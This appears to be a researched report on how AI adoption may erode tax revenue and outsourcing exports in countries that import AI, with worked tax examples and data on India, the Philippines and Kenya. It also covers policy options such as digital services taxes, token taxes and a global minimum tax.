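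Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spends 50,000 a year to employ a worker, and the government takes 20,000 of that in income tax and social contributions. She spends the remaining 30,000, which includes 5,000 of VAT at a rate of 20%, so the government collects 25,000 in all. The company then replaces her with a foreign AI service that costs 10,000, and she does not find another job. The supplier pays no tax in the country on its 10,000. The government's revenue now depends on what happens to the 40,000 the company saves.

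| What happens to the 40,000 | Tax on income or profit | VAT | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: part of the worker's pay | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | – |
| Profit for owners at home, taxed at 25% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | −10,000 |
| Profit booked abroad | 0 | 0 | 0 | −25,000 |
| Lower prices; customers buy more imports | 0 | 0 | 0 | −25,000 |
| Lower prices; customers buy more from businesses that employ people at home | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 | −5,000 |

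If the saving becomes profit for owners at home, the government collects 10,000 from the company and another 5,000 in VAT when the owners spend the rest. It may also tax their dividends, which would reduce the loss.

The saving could become foreign profit in two ways. An AI supplier without serious competitors could raise its fee from 10,000 to 50,000. Or the employer could be a foreign company's subsidiary and send the money to its parent as a licence fee. In both cases there is no local profit to tax, and the owners spend the money abroad. If the subsidiary declared the profit locally, the government would still collect 10,000.

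Lower prices don't increase total VAT revenue, even if customers spend everything they save. A price cut of 40,000 before VAT saves customers 48,000, including 8,000 in VAT that the government no longer collects on the cheaper product. When customers spend the 48,000 on other things, the government gets that 8,000 back, but this replaces none of the 25,000 that the worker's job used to bring in.

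How much more the government recovers depends on what the customers buy. If they buy imports, it recovers nothing more. If they buy restaurant meals or haircuts, the 40,000 becomes other people's wages, and the government collects 20,000 in tax on them. It then loses only the 5,000 it would have collected on the money that now goes to the AI supplier. ITIF expects something close to this second case across the economy.

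A tax on AI services would not easily fill the gap. The government would need a 200% tax on a 10,000 fee to replace 20,000 in labour taxes, which would triple what the company pays for the service. If the supplier could charge 50,000, a 40% tax would be enough, but the supplier would have to absorb it, because the worker would be cheaper at any higher price. Taxes on AI sales can therefore raise a lot only if rates are extreme or suppliers charge a lot, and competition may keep their prices low.

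### How large could the loss be?

Ieong and colleagues, writing for Windfall Trust, a group that studies the economics of AI, simulated these effects for an average OECD country under six scenarios. The scenarios rest on assumptions about how much income moves from wages to profits, where the profits end up, and how much of the gain reaches people as lower prices. Total tax revenue over ten years is roughly flat under the most favourable assumptions and falls by up to 15% under the least favourable. After subtracting the cost of supporting displaced workers, the decline is up to 28%, even with spending assumptions that Ieong and colleagues call relatively modest.

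These results are not meant as predictions, and users can change the assumptions in an accompanying simulator. Using an average OECD country also hides large differences between members. The United States, itself a member, would collect tax on many of the profits that other members lose. Still, even the best of the six scenarios would not help governments that are counting on AI to pay for ageing populations.

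Bastani and colleagues isolate the effect of foreign ownership by modelling an EU economy in which machines take over a further 5% of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. This would reduce workers' share of national income by about as much as it fell worldwide between 1975 and 2012. In the model, everyone stays employed, and output grows by about 12%, wages by 2.8% and income from capital by 23%.

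If residents own the new capital (machines and software) and public services grow in line with demand, the government's deficit rises by 0.87% of value added, which is roughly the size of the economy. Tax revenue also rises in this case, but more slowly than the economy. If foreigners own all the new capital and pay tax only in their home countries, the deficit rises by 2.9% of value added. If they pay tax where the capital is used, it rises by 0.8%.

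The budget therefore depends more on where the owners of the new capital pay tax than on who they are. But ownership does matter to residents. When foreigners own the capital, residents' incomes grow only through wages, and public services barely grow. The deficit stays small partly because people can afford less.

Bastani and colleagues may also be too optimistic in their estimates about taxing capital where it is used. A tax inspector can visit a robot in a German factory, but when a German company uses a model running in Virginia, the capital is abroad and the German government would have to tax the company's payment for it.

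Governments could avoid some of the pressure by spending less. In the same model, keeping pensions and other cash benefits constant in real terms would save about 2% of value added, which is more than the deficit would grow if residents owned the capital. Pensioners would then get a smaller share of a richer economy.

Countries that build frontier AI have a milder form of the same problem. TaxProf Blog's *How potential AI futures would play out in the current tax system* (2026) reports a projection that rapid AI growth could raise US federal revenue by up to $216 billion in 2030, or 3.3% above the official baseline. The gain would be about twice as large if income did not move from labour to capital. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a RAND report, is more pessimistic. It finds that if AI replaces workers, higher corporate profits will not make up for the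 lost labour taxes unless Congress raises corporate tax rates considerably. Congress at least has that option, whereas a parliament in Ottawa or Nairobi could raise its corporate tax rate to 90% and still collect nothing from a company that declares no profit there.

### Could governments tax the remaining wages more?

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing labour. They write national output as

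Y = AK<sup>α</sup>L<sup>1−α</sup>

where K is capital, L is labour, A is productivity, α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and 1 − α is the workers' share. At a tax rate τ, people supply labour in proportion to (1 − τ)<sup>ε</sup>. A higher ε means that they cut back more when the tax rises. Korinek and Lockwood hold the capital stock and the consumption tax constant.

Revenue is the tax rate times wages, and wages fall as people work less. It is therefore proportional to τ(1 − τ)<sup>ε(1−α)</sup>, which peaks at

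τ* = 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α))

At that rate, labour taxes as a share of output are

R<sub>max</sub> / Y = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε set at 0.5 for illustration, the formula gives these values:

| Workers' share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Most that labour taxes can raise, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

The ceiling on labour tax revenue falls almost in step with the workers' share of value added, and reaches zero when that share does. Current revenue is well below the ceiling, however. In the EU, workers get about 52% of value added and pay about 37% of that in tax, so labour taxes come to about 19% of value added. The ceiling would fall to that level only if the workers' share dropped to about 21%, and the government would then need a tax rate of about 90% to raise the same share of value added. Voters would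 presumably object long before the rate got that high.

The formula gives only a share of output. Korinek and Lockwood point out that wages and the taxes on them might still rise in absolute terms if AI makes the economy much larger.

Their main advice is to rely more on consumption taxes. They prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. A 25% consumption tax, for instance, has the same effect as taking 20% of both. Owners of AI therefore pay the tax when they spend their profits.

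The model has no foreign owners, though, so its advice is less useful to a country that imports its AI. An American shareholder spends most of her profits in America, where the importing country can't tax that spending. If the country's own residents own little AI capital and earn less from work, a tax on their spending reaches much the same shrinking income as a tax on their wages, although it also reaches past savings.

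### Digital services taxes and American retaliation

Governments could instead tax what foreign AI companies sell in the country. A digital services tax usually takes a few per cent of the revenue that large technology companies earn from local users. Because the tax applies to revenue rather than profit, a company cannot avoid it by closing an office or paying licence fees to a sister company. More than a dozen countries have such taxes, but governments wrote many of them for advertising, search engines and online marketplaces, and might have to extend them to AI subscriptions.

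*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares several taxes in a computer model of a country that licenses AI from a foreign owner. In the model, the owner's profit from its intellectual property equals about an eighth of the country's output and leaves the country as a licence fee. A tax on AI revenue or on the outgoing payments captures this profit, but corporate taxes and taxes on robots or computing mostly miss it, and a wealth tax fails because the owners live abroad. Without an effective tax, foreigners gradually come to own about 70% of the country's capital.

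The ranking partly follows from how Wossnig set up the model. If the profit leaves as a licence fee, a tax on local profits will miss it. The results still suggest what a government should try to tax if it expects AI companies to behave this way. The size of the profit is much less certain, and the 70% should be read as an illustration.

The United States can make such a tax very expensive for another country, though it cannot stop that country from passing it. On 26 June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies. He said the tariff would override existing trade deals (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). The threat came a day after the EU had ratified such a deal, and the EU refused to back down (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services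 taxes*, 2026).

A country could lose far more from US tariffs than it would gain by taxing AI services. Suppose it buys $10 billion of AI services a year from American companies and exports $50 billion of goods to the United States. A 3% tax on those services would raise $300 million, while a retaliatory tariff of 100% would put most of the $50 billion at risk. A finance minister might reasonably decide against the tax even if she thought the threat was probably a bluff.

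Trump could find it hard to carry out the threat as quickly as he promised. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers, and the law he turned to next allows tariffs for only 150 days. Section 301 of the Trade Act allows retaliation against unfair practices, but only after an investigation. His administration has used it readily. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reports that in July he announced an investigation into the EU over its fines on technology companies. In November the US trade office ruled against 14 economies in a dispute over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026).

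A government could also use a withholding tax. A local company that buys a foreign AI service would keep back, say, 10% of the payment and send it to the tax office. This is easier to enforce because the government deals only with companies on its own territory. The main obstacle is tax treaties, many of which forbid or limit withholding on royalties and treat fees for services as ordinary business profits. The UN's model tax treaty has an optional clause, Article 12B, that lets the customer's country tax payments for automated digital services. But the clause applies only if both countries accept it, so the United States can refuse.

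### Token taxes

AI models process text in small pieces called tokens, and developers often charge by the token. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on this use. The developer would pay a percentage of each customer's bill to the country where the customer is, so a country could collect the tax even if it had no AI developers or data centres.

Several American politicians and executives proposed taxes on AI use in 2026, some charged per token. According to Wossnig's summary, Dave Friedman objects that a token is only an accounting unit, and developers can change how their models divide up text so that the same work uses fewer tokens. The price of a token has also been falling so fast that a fixed charge would soon be either far too high or too low to matter. Charging a percentage of the bill avoids most of these problems, but it makes the tax hard to distinguish from a digital services tax.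 The government then needs token counts mainly to check that the bill is accurate.

Friedman also objects that taxing domestic providers would help their foreign competitors. This is a serious problem for the United States, but it matters less to a country with no major providers of its own, as long as it taxes every company that sells there.

Business use is a bigger problem for a token tax. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one company sells to another would be exempt. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) support the same exemption because taxing businesses' purchases would add tax at each stage of production and discourage useful investment. Their economic reasoning is sound, but in the worked example the employer buys the AI, so the token tax would raise nothing from the service that replaced the worker.

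A government could drop the exemption and accept the damage. The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) reports a warning from the British think tank IPPR that if the UK were the only country to tax tokens, its service companies would pay a tax that their foreign rivals avoided. The UK would also have to ask foreign companies to submit to continuous audits.

To check the bills, Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to verify token counts from outside the model. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate based on typical use. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues admit that nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages. The largest cloud companies are also American, so an importing country would depend on them to enforce its tax, and the US government might well forbid them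 to share the data.

Companies that run an open-weight model on their own machines could avoid the tax entirely. Irwin and colleagues treat this as evasion and suggest monitoring advanced chips. But it may help an importing country more than it hurts, because no licence fee goes abroad and the government can tax any extra profit the company makes as a result in the normal way.

Irwin and colleagues accept that the United States or China could try to block token taxes, as the United States has done with digital services taxes. They suggest that countries act in groups, and point out that the EU passed its privacy law and its AI Act despite American opposition. A large group would be harder to punish, because American consumers would pay more for a wide range of imports. But both laws came before the threat of a 100% tariff, and the July investigation was a response to how the EU enforces its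 rules. A bloc as large as the EU could probably keep a token tax if its members were willing to bear the cost, while most single countries could not. This applies mainly to American retaliation, because China has had less reason to fight over such taxes, which mostly target American companies.

### A global corporate tax

An international agreement could change which countries have the right to tax profits. More than 140 countries have backed a two-part plan negotiated through the OECD.

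Pillar One would let countries tax some of the profit that the largest companies make from local customers, even if those companies have no office in the country. It covers a quarter of any profit above 10% of revenue. Suppose an AI company has $100 billion in revenue and $30 billion in profit. Its profit above 10% of revenue is $20 billion, and a quarter of that is $5 billion. A country that provides a tenth of the revenue could tax $500 million of that profit. At a 25% tax rate, it would collect $125 million, less than half of the $300 million that a 3% digital services tax would raise on the same $10 billion of sales.

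Pillar Two sets a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinationals. It makes tax havens less attractive, but does little for a country where a company has only customers. The country where the company books its profit has the first claim to the extra tax, and the company's home country usually comes next. Other countries share what is left according to how many employees and physical assets the company has in each.

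Windfall Trust proposes building on both parts by raising the share of profit that Pillar One covers from 25% to as much as 50%, and lifting the minimum tax above the rates that most countries charge, perhaps to 25%. It roughly estimates that the higher minimum would raise at least $400 billion a year. Doubling the Pillar One share would give the country in the example $250 million.

The United States has something close to a veto here, because most of the companies concerned are American and the plan depends on its cooperation. Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections. In 2025 the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from Pillar Two. TaxWatch's *A blank cheque?* estimates that this could spare those companies about $40.5 billion a year in tax. TaxWatch also points out that, despite this concession, the United States kept the right to retaliate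 against digital services taxes. Windfall Trust acknowledges that its proposal has little chance for now and hopes that a later American government, or a crisis, will change that.

### The UN tax convention

Many developing countries felt that the OECD process served rich countries, and in 2024 UN members voted to negotiate a separate tax convention. The talks are due to finish in 2027. One of the first two protocols covers taxes on services sold across borders, which would include AI.

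Some campaigners want a more radical change, unitary taxation, which Tax Justice Network's *The 500 billion dollar decision for the world* (2026) examines. Governments would treat a multinational as a single company and divide its profit between countries using a formula based on, for example, sales. Licence fees between its subsidiaries would then no longer affect where its profit is taxed. Tax havens and some countries where multinationals have their headquarters would be among the immediate losers, so they have a reason to resist.

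The United States left the UN talks in February 2025. It cannot prevent the other members from adopting a convention by vote, but the convention would bind only the countries that join it. Existing tax treaties with the United States would stay in force, including their rule about local offices, and a country that ignored them would risk the same tariffs as before. The convention could still help many countries introduce a common tax at the same time, which a single government would find hard to arrange.

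### American proposals for public stakes in AI companies

Some American politicians want the public to own part of AI companies. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders that would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares into a public fund. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* reports that President Trump is considering voluntary government stakes, and that both Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon have called for stakes of 50%.

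A share of the company avoids many problems with taxing profits, since it keeps its value wherever the company books its income. But Windfall Trust notes that it would benefit only US citizens. A displaced call-centre worker in Manila would get nothing, even if her former employer's payments had helped make the shares valuable.

An American tax that AI companies paid in shares to a public fund could even leave other countries worse off. The legal scholars whose proposal Sanders drew on see it as an advantage that such a tax also reaches foreign investors. A Canadian pension fund that owned part of an AI company would therefore lose some of its stake to the American public. Windfall Trust warns that a government with shares in AI companies has a reason to protect their profits from regulation. The American government would have the same reason to protect those profits from foreign taxes, and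 voters who received dividends from the fund might support it.

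## How could foreign AI replace a country's workers and exports?

American banks move helplines to Manila mainly because wages are lower there, a practice economists call labour arbitrage. If a bank later switches to an AI service, the Philippines loses the helpline jobs and the payroll taxes on them, even if nobody in the country has adopted AI.

### From cheap labour to advanced industry

South Korea is the usual example of a country that grew rich by starting with cheap labour. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) traces its path from textiles in the 1960s to heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s. Income per person rose from $67 in 1953 to about $33,000 in 2020. (Dollar prices rose roughly tenfold in those years, so the real gain was closer to fiftyfold.)

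South Korean firms won their first export orders because simple clothes took little machinery to make and Koreans made them for a fraction of the American wage. The profits helped pay for the next industry. Workers who assembled electronics learned precision manufacturing, supervisors learned quality control, and many of them later joined other firms or started their own. South Korea also had capable institutions and American support, which many poor countries lack.

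In a 2018 article on TechCentral, Kai-Fu Lee describes two versions of this climb. China began with cheap factory goods and moved on to more advanced ones. India used its many English speakers to sell office work, such as call handling and software testing, and hoped to move up from there. Several African governments have since chosen the Indian version. Kenya wants to create a million outsourcing jobs in five years, and since 2013 Rwanda has been building internet infrastructure to attract remote work.

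### The step that fails

A company sends a task abroad if a foreign worker does it for less, after counting the extra trouble of managing her from a distance. If she costs w an hour and completes q tasks in that time, and distance adds c to each task, the company pays w/q + c per task. An AI service that does the same task for a price a then limits what she can cost:

w < q(a − c)

Suppose a call-center agent in the Philippines costs $6 an hour and resolves six calls an hour, and managing her from America adds 50 cents a call. Each call then costs the company $1.50, compared with $4 for an American agent. AI at $3 a call would replace the American agent but not the Filipino one. AI at $1 a call would replace her too, unless her hourly cost fell to $3. If AI cost 50 cents a call, no wage would be low enough to keep her job, because managing her would already cost that much.

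South Korea would have been stuck at the first step in such a market. A country without advanced industry sells simple work because it has little else to sell. If nobody buys that work, the country doesn't get the profits or practice it needs to develop its next industry. Countries that already have advanced industries can sell other things.

AI could also make the first step into manufacturing too expensive. An AI Frontiers article argues that automated cutting, sorting and inspection make a competitive factory more expensive, so access to capital matters more relative to cheap labour. The article mentions a prediction that Bangladesh could lose as much as 60% of its garment jobs within 15 years. But it acknowledges that there is no concrete evidence yet of AI's effect on manufacturing, so the argument has to be tested mainly on services.

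### Three ways to lose the work

Foreign clients may stop buying a country's services if AI can do the work instead. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, expect some companies that moved IT support and telemarketing abroad to bring the work home and automate it. The exporting country would lose jobs and foreign income, and would find it harder to pay for imports.

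Local firms may also lose customers to foreign competitors that use AI, even if neither the local firms nor their customers use AI themselves. As Leicht puts it, "it's enough for it to reach your rivals and adversaries." Suppose a Kenyan and a British translation agency bid for work from a Dutch publisher. If the British agency uses AI to halve its price, the Kenyan agency loses the contract. The British agency could win customers in Nairobi the same way.

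Finally, local employers may replace their own staff with imported AI, as a Nairobi bank might do with its clerks.

| How the work is lost | Who decides | Would a ban on AI at home stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign clients use AI instead of outsourcing | Companies abroad | No |
| Foreign competitors use AI to undercut local firms | Customers at home and abroad | No, and local firms could not respond in kind |
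| Local employers replace staff with imported AI | Employers at home | Yes, if the government can enforce it |

A government could also block imports made with AI to protect local firms' sales at home, if officials could identify those imports. But it could not protect the firms' sales abroad, because it has no authority over how an American bank runs its helpline or which translator a Dutch publisher chooses.

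### India's software exporters

In India, hiring slowed before exports did. The World Bank (2025) found that monthly job listings in South Asia fell by about 20%, relative to other occupations, in the white-collar jobs that AI can most easily replace. Business services and IT had the largest losses, especially for entry-level workers. The Bank used a database of 28 million listings from 2020 to 2025, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?*

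Data up to mid-2025 in *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge, 2026) show that India's exports of computer services rose strongly over much of the same period. If many foreign clients had been replacing their Indian suppliers with AI, exports should have weakened. More likely, the suppliers used AI to do more work with fewer recruits. A ban on AI in India might have preserved some of those jobs for a while, but would also have made the suppliers less competitive.

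To isolate the effect of AI, the Bank's economists compared outsourcing occupations with others before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and allowed for anything that affected all occupations in a given month. This removes the effects of an ordinary recession or a general shift to remote work, but not those of a shock that hit outsourcing alone. Technology companies had overhired during the pandemic and were cutting back around when ChatGPT appeared, so some of the 20% may be unrelated to AI.

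By 2026 foreign clients were also pushing down prices. IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) covers a BNP Paribas analysis of 15 Indian IT companies. Clients want the savings from AI passed on to them, which shrinks older contracts. The bank expects the companies' revenue, excluding acquisitions, to fall in the year to March 2027. Infosys, one of the largest, cut its revenue growth forecast to between 1% and 2%, according to IANS's *Infosys posts flat PAT at Rs 7,823 crore* (2026). AI is only one of the reasons, and Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) also cites economic uncertainty and geopolitics.

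Price cuts can reduce a country's export income before anyone loses a job. If AI lets an Indian team maintain a client's software in 20% less time, and the client gets a 20% price cut in return, India earns 20% less for the same service. India's IT companies have protected their profit margins so far. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *India’s IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* that Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) kept its operating margin at 24% and Infosys kept its at 21% in the quarter to September 2026.

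Employment has held up better than forecasts of mass replacement suggest. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reports that India's five largest IT companies added 16,055 staff between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 a year earlier. The comparison makes 2026 look stronger than it was, because TCS had laid off nearly 20,000 people the year before. The companies employ more than a million people, so their combined workforce grew by less than 2%. Overall IT hiring fell by 3% over the year, while hiring for AI, cloud, security and specialised engineering roles grew by about 16%.

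### How much of the slowdown is due to AI?

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) is the best attempt to separate AI's effect on hiring from other causes. It studied 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, when GitHub launched the AI assistant Copilot for large companies in January 2023. Such companies find it easiest to adopt new software when an existing contract comes up for review, and the review dates for their GitHub contracts were set before Copilot launched. Firms with early reviews therefore tended to adopt Copilot sooner, for a reason unrelated to how their business was doing. Firms with early and late reviews faced the same interest rates, spread of remote work and correction of pandemic overhiring, so a difference in hiring between them probably comes from Copilot.

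After a year, the firms that adopted Copilot because of an early review were hiring 29% fewer technical workers (about 39 a quarter instead of 55), but they did not lay off more people. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not clearly change.

Technical hiring across all the firms fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of that decline to Copilot, depending on how closely the behavior of adopters they could not measure matched that of adopters they could. By their estimates, about half or more of the decline had other causes.

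The results for India are much less certain. A year after a review, technical hiring was about 6% lower in India and 3% lower in the firms' home countries. The margin of error for India runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 36%, so the data can't show whether hiring fell more there. The data also cover only people on the firms' own payrolls, not those who work for them through contractors such as TCS. The study ends in June 2025, so it measures the effects of a much weaker tool than the AI agents that programmers use now.

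The Indian companies show almost the opposite pattern by age. New graduates made up 60 to 65% of their net hiring in 2026, Business Standard reports, while people with five to twelve years' experience lost jobs in software maintenance, testing and support. This may be because contractors under pressure to cut prices prefer cheap recruits, while multinationals value experienced staff who know their systems.

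### Call centres in the Philippines

The Philippine outsourcing industry, which consists mostly of call centres, is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and earned $40 billion, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Contact centres and related services alone added about 60,000 workers that year. Ayeng's *IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast* (2026) reports that the industry was aiming for 1.97 million jobs and $42 billion in export revenue in 2026.

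However, job growth is slowing. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that revenue grew by 9.2% and employment by 8.2% in 2023, while the forecasts for 2026 are 5.3% and 3.6%. The industry association has also lowered its goals for 2028. *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) describes two scenarios, and in the slower one the industry employs fewer people than in 2025.

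| | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40.3 billion | 1.89 million | $21,300 | Newsbytes.PH |
| 2026, target | $42 billion | 1.97 million | $21,300 | Ayeng |
| 2028, slower growth | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 | Newsbytes.PH |
| 2028, faster growth | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 | Newsbytes.PH |
| 2028, original goal from 2022 | $59 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 | Ammachchi |

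The association's president presents this as a shift from counting workers to raising the value each one creates, as Quiambao (2026), in *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*, reports. The figures suggest something simpler. Revenue per worker in 2028 is about the same in both new scenarios as in the 2022 goal, so the association has mainly reduced the amount of business it expects, and jobs roughly in proportion. (Revenue per worker could also stay level if AI let each agent handle more calls and clients took the savings as lower prices.)

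The industry would lose business if clients switched to AI, but also if the US discouraged companies from moving call centres abroad, as a bill in Congress and proposals from the US telecoms regulator would do. Clients may already be delaying expansion because of these measures. The economist JC Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times that industry totals cannot isolate AI's effect, because firms may cut some jobs while adding others, and might have hired more without AI.

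The totals may also include people without work. Philippine employers can suspend staff for up to six months without dismissing them, which is called "floating status". Former employees of the American outsourcing company TTEC complained to the labour department about losing their jobs, which they said happened because the telecoms company Verizon ended its contract. Ammachchi reports allegations that TTEC suspended at least 1,500 people, but nobody has shown that AI took over their work.

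### Kenyan data work and online freelancers

Kenya's outsourcing includes data work, such as labelling the images and text that companies use to train AI. In April 2026, the data-work company Sama announced 1,108 layoffs at its Nairobi office after Meta ended a contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Perrigo reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) that Sama was closing down by November.

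Sama blamed lawsuits for its closure, and neither report attributes the lost jobs to AI, so the case is not evidence that AI replaced workers in Nairobi. It does show how much a single foreign client can matter to them.

Online freelancing offers clearer evidence of clients using AI instead of people. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a paper on Bangladeshi freelancers, cites a study of a leading freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding work that AI could automate had fallen by 21% relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

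The comparison is within one platform, so a general economic slump or a change in the platform's popularity should affect both kinds of work. Coincidence is also less likely because there were two declines, each following a different tool. Freelancers have no long contracts, so their work may disappear sooner than a large supplier's.

### What workers lose besides wages

Call-centre workers were already in a weak position to strike, because a client could move the work to another country. But moving it takes time, because new staff must be hired and trained. A client with a good enough AI service could redirect calls much faster. Even if the workers' employer accepted all their demands, it might still lose the contract, because the foreign client makes that decision. Philippine unions want a law to close what they call the floating-status loophole. The law might make it more expensive to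 suspend workers, but it could not force a foreign client to return.

Skilled workers can also threaten to leave the country. A programmer in Hyderabad with a job offer from Texas can ask her employer for more money, and her government has a reason to make staying attractive. She loses that leverage if the Texan firm stops recruiting people like her. Raymond and Dillon's findings suggest that junior programmers would lose it first, because firms kept hiring experienced engineers and demanded stronger qualifications from them. American visa policy has a similar effect for reasons unrelated to AI. A nurse's chance of work abroad depends much less on what AI can do with text or code.

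Drago and Laine argue that governments have less reason to fund schools when they no longer need taxable workers. Parents also have less reason to pay for a degree that no longer leads to a first job. South Asia already has too few jobs for its young people. About 16 million enter the labour market each year, but only about 10 million find work, according to the World Bank.

Education may still raise some people's wages. The World Bank also found that jobs requiring AI skills pay nearly 30% more than other white-collar jobs. Education spending might then shift towards the students most likely to get such jobs, leaving less for those who would once have worked in a call centre. Punongbayan warns that companies may soon demand experienced workers while automating the simple tasks that used to give recruits experience, and recommends paid apprenticeships.

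### Work that may stay

Most people in poor countries do work that AI cannot yet do. The World Bank estimates that only 7% of South Asian jobs are at high risk of automation, compared with 15% in other emerging economies, because so many South Asians farm or do manual work. A later World Bank study, reported by Business Today (2026), similarly found that the most exposed sectors account for relatively few jobs in developing countries.

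Those few jobs are disproportionately important. Ohnsorge finds that AI exposure is greatest in the most productive sectors, including the services India exports. The 7% figure is probably too low, because her exposure scores come from research published in 2023 and AI has improved a lot since then.

AI can also make outsourced workers more competitive. A study that Punongbayan cites found that an AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve 15% more issues an hour. The least experienced agents gained the most. In the earlier example, the Filipino agent would handle 6.9 calls an hour instead of six, and the cost of a call would fall from $1.50 to about $1.37, not counting the cost of the assistant. The call centre would need 13% fewer agents for the same number of calls. It would keep all its agents only if lower prices, or work taken from American agents, brought in 15% more calls.

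Whether AI will be cheaper than offshore workers is also uncertain. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2030, resolving a customer's problem will cost more with generative AI than with an offshore agent. AI would then be a greater threat to American call-centre workers than to Filipino ones. But the price of using a given model has been falling quickly, so the forecast depends on companies using much more AI for each call or on suppliers raising their prices.

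Work that requires a person's presence is safer still, at least until robots improve. Lee recommends that poorer countries develop tourism, culture and care for the elderly. He also lists hotline call centres, although the same article predicts that AI will take over routine customer service. Much in-person work cannot replace lost exports, because hairdressers and carers mostly serve people nearby. AI may not replace a hairdresser in Manila, but if many of her customers work in call centres, her income depends on the same foreign clients as theirs. Tourism does bring in foreign money, but a country needs safe streets, transport and attractions, and it has to compete for visitors with other countries that are also developing tourism.

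## Can countries that only buy AI still gain from it?

A call-centre worker in Manila may lose her job to foreign AI, but the city's hospitals and banks can buy the same AI and get more done with it. If AI stays cheap and buyers use it well, countries without frontier AI could end up richer, contrary to the scenarios of decline.

### The case for buyers

In *Three theses on AI value capture* (May 2026), Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect competition to hold down the price of using models, and profits to go to chip makers and to firms that apply AI well. They think the leading AI companies are wrong to bet hundreds of billions of dollars that whoever has the most capable model will keep most of the value it creates.

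A frontier model may be worth a great deal to a customer, and the customer keeps most of that value as long as several companies offer something similar. A company that uses a language model only sends text to a supplier and gets text back, so it can change suppliers by changing a setting. It also keeps the data it used to adapt the model to its own work. Leaving Facebook is harder because a user leaves her friends behind. If the frontier developers all raised their prices, many customers could move to open-weight models.

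AI companies can have large revenues and still earn little profit. Anthropic told investors in May to expect revenue of $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and its first operating profit, about $559 million (5% of revenue). Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect developers to spend whatever they earn on the next model, because rivals soon catch up with a developer that stops. They compare this with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, put its scanner revenue into staying ahead, and needed a rescue by 1980.

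Chip makers are in a stronger position because their customers have few alternatives. AI chips took up 9% of the output of TSMC's N3 production process in 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis projects 60% for 2026 and 90% for 2027. Nvidia and the big cloud companies have long contracts for this capacity that newcomers cannot quickly match. This benefits Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands, which all supply chips or the equipment to make them. Other countries benefit less. Portugal, for example, gains nothing if profit moves from an American model developer to an American chip designer such as Nvidia. Scarce chips also weaken the limit that free models place on AI prices, because running a free model still requires chips.

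Garicano and Saa-Requejo also argue that factors other than intelligence limit most organisations. A tax authority can already use AI to search returns for signs of fraud. A better model would find somewhat more, but officials would still have to justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal. The United States spent $27 billion from 2009 on digitising hospital records, but more than a decade later physicians spent about half their day on those records and a quarter with patients. A country whose firms reorganise well could therefore gain more from a six-month-old model than a country whose firms reorganise badly gains from the newest one.

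Data on AI use fit this argument. *AI's Economic Winners*, an article from the American foreign-policy think tank CFR, cites a Microsoft report that ranks countries by the share of people who used generative AI in late 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top, and the United States came twenty-fourth. In a European Central Bank survey from the same period, only 7% of firms used AI significantly, and firms most often named a lack of AI skills as the main barrier. But high use does not guarantee large gains, and both sets of figures predate the models of 2026.

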